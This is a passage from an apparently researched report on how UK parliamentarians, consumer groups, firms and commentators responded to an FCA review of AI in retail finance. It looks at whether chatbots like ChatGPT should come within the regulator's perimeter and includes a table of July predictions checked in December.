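The Treasury Committee questioned the FCA's leaders on 15 July, nine days after publication. Its chair, Meg Hillier, suggested to Rathi that he thought the FCA could extend its perimeter to include AI. He replied that this meant "thinking very differently about the perimeter", because the boundaries between industries and countries were blurring, but he neither confirmed nor rejected her suggestion.

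Hillier also doubted that the FCA could compete with AI companies for staff. Rathi mentioned rumours of pay packages of $200 million or $300 million and accepted that the FCA could not match them. "We are outgunned," Hillier said. When she asked whether companies such as OpenAI would be open to regulation, Rathi said that some technology companies work closely with the authorities while others have "a more libertarian view of the world".

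Harriett Baldwin, a Conservative member, was more concerned about the rules on regulated firms. She complained that constituents badly want help with life-changing decisions and are getting it from AI while the industry's expertise goes unused. Sarah Pritchard, the FCA's deputy chief executive, answered that the FCA had authorised eight firms to give targeted support since April and had spoken to 30 in total. The FCA thinks the scheme could benefit 23 million people.

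Pritchard confirmed that AI models "as they are currently constructed" are outside the perimeter. She urged people to use the FCA's Firm Checker, an online tool that shows whether a firm is authorised, though people who already believe they are protected have little reason to check.

On 2 September, Hughes (2026) reported in *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* that members of the House of Lords had challenged the FCA over whether platforms such as ChatGPT should come within its remit.

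The Treasury would have to make any change to the perimeter, but ministers do not appear to have said publicly whether they support one. A possible change of Chancellor may be part of the reason. At the July hearing, John Glen, a former Treasury minister, said the country seemed "extremely likely" to get a new one.

### Consumer groups and AI providers

Which? and Citizens Advice both gave Mills their views before he published. Which? (2026) promised in March to keep consumers' interests at the centre of the debate about AI in retail finance. Citizens Advice thought accurate AI advice could help people, but reported that the advice it saw often lacked nuance. Neither organisation appears to have published a response to the finished Review. The chatbot tests Which? published in July are useful evidence, but not a position on who should regulate the companies behind the chatbots.

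OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have commented publicly on the Review since Seers reported on it. They have little reason to, because the FCA's current view suits them. But only they know what authorisation would cost them and whether they would stop answering questions about money. Both points are central to whether regulation would do more good than harm.

### Where the responses conflict

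Almost everyone who spoke for a regulated firm wanted fairer competition with AI tools, but they disagreed about how to get it. Byrnes would raise the duties on AI, while Hunt and Baldwin would let regulated firms do more. The FCA could do both, but only Byrnes's approach would help someone who loses money after asking ChatGPT.

Some think better information is enough. David Brooks of the consultancy Broadstone wants people to treat AI as a starting point rather than a substitute for advice, and says improving public understanding of its limits matters as much as improving the technology. This is close to the FCA's position. According to Professional Adviser, the regulator defended not seeking legislation as "the appropriate proportionate response". Fatchett would presumably reject both this view and Byrnes's, and ask the FCA to enforce existing law first.

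The FCA has a reason to wait while the scale of harm is unknown, but it is also not pressing hard for the disclaimers it wants from AI providers. EconoTimes reports that the regulator set no deadline for them.

Byrnes said the work on the perimeter "cannot wait" and praised the FCA for "urgently examining" it, although the FCA had not started doing so. Rathi agrees that the system is too slow, but he blames the time it takes to pass legislation. He told MPs that the Treasury should have a statutory deadline, perhaps 30 days, to say whether it will act on an FCA recommendation. He also said regulators may need more delegated authority because waiting 18 months or two years for a new law is too slow for markets.

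Rathi's complaint is reasonable, but it is a weak argument for delaying the perimeter review. If legislation takes years, the FCA has more reason to collect evidence early. A 30-day deadline for ministers would achieve nothing if the FCA never made a recommendation.

### July's predictions in December

Several commentators made predictions in July that it was possible to check by early December.

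| Prediction | Who made it | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| The FCA will review the perimeter within three to six months | A&O Shearman | The FCA had announced no such study, with a month of Mills's timetable left |
| The FCA will publish examples of good and poor practice in 2026 | A&O Shearman and TLT | It did so on 19 October |
| The FCA will focus on whether governance keeps pace with AI | Freshfields | Governance was a main subject of the October examples |
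| The FCA will take a more "hands on" approach to firms' AI | A&O Shearman | Partly true: it published examples and expectations, but no new requirements |
| The Senior Managers Regime and Consumer Duty will not change | A&O Shearman | True of AI, but a bill already before Parliament would reform the Senior Managers Regime for other reasons |
| The FCA will begin a substantial new phase of work | Matthew Gregory of Norton Rose Fulbright, in International Adviser | Partly true: the FCA was fitting six of the seven recommendations into existing work |

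The predictions about regulated firms were the most accurate, although the easiest of them repeated what the FCA had announced on 6 July. The FCA may still become more hands-on. EconoTimes reports that Rusu wants firms to include significant AI failures and near misses in their reports of major incidents, which would give supervisors information they do not routinely get now.

The only firm prediction about general-purpose models has so far not come true. On 10 September, two months into Mills's timetable, Hughes (2026) reported in *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* that the FCA was still only considering a review of its perimeter. A&O Shearman had advised both AI companies and regulated firms to watch for that review.
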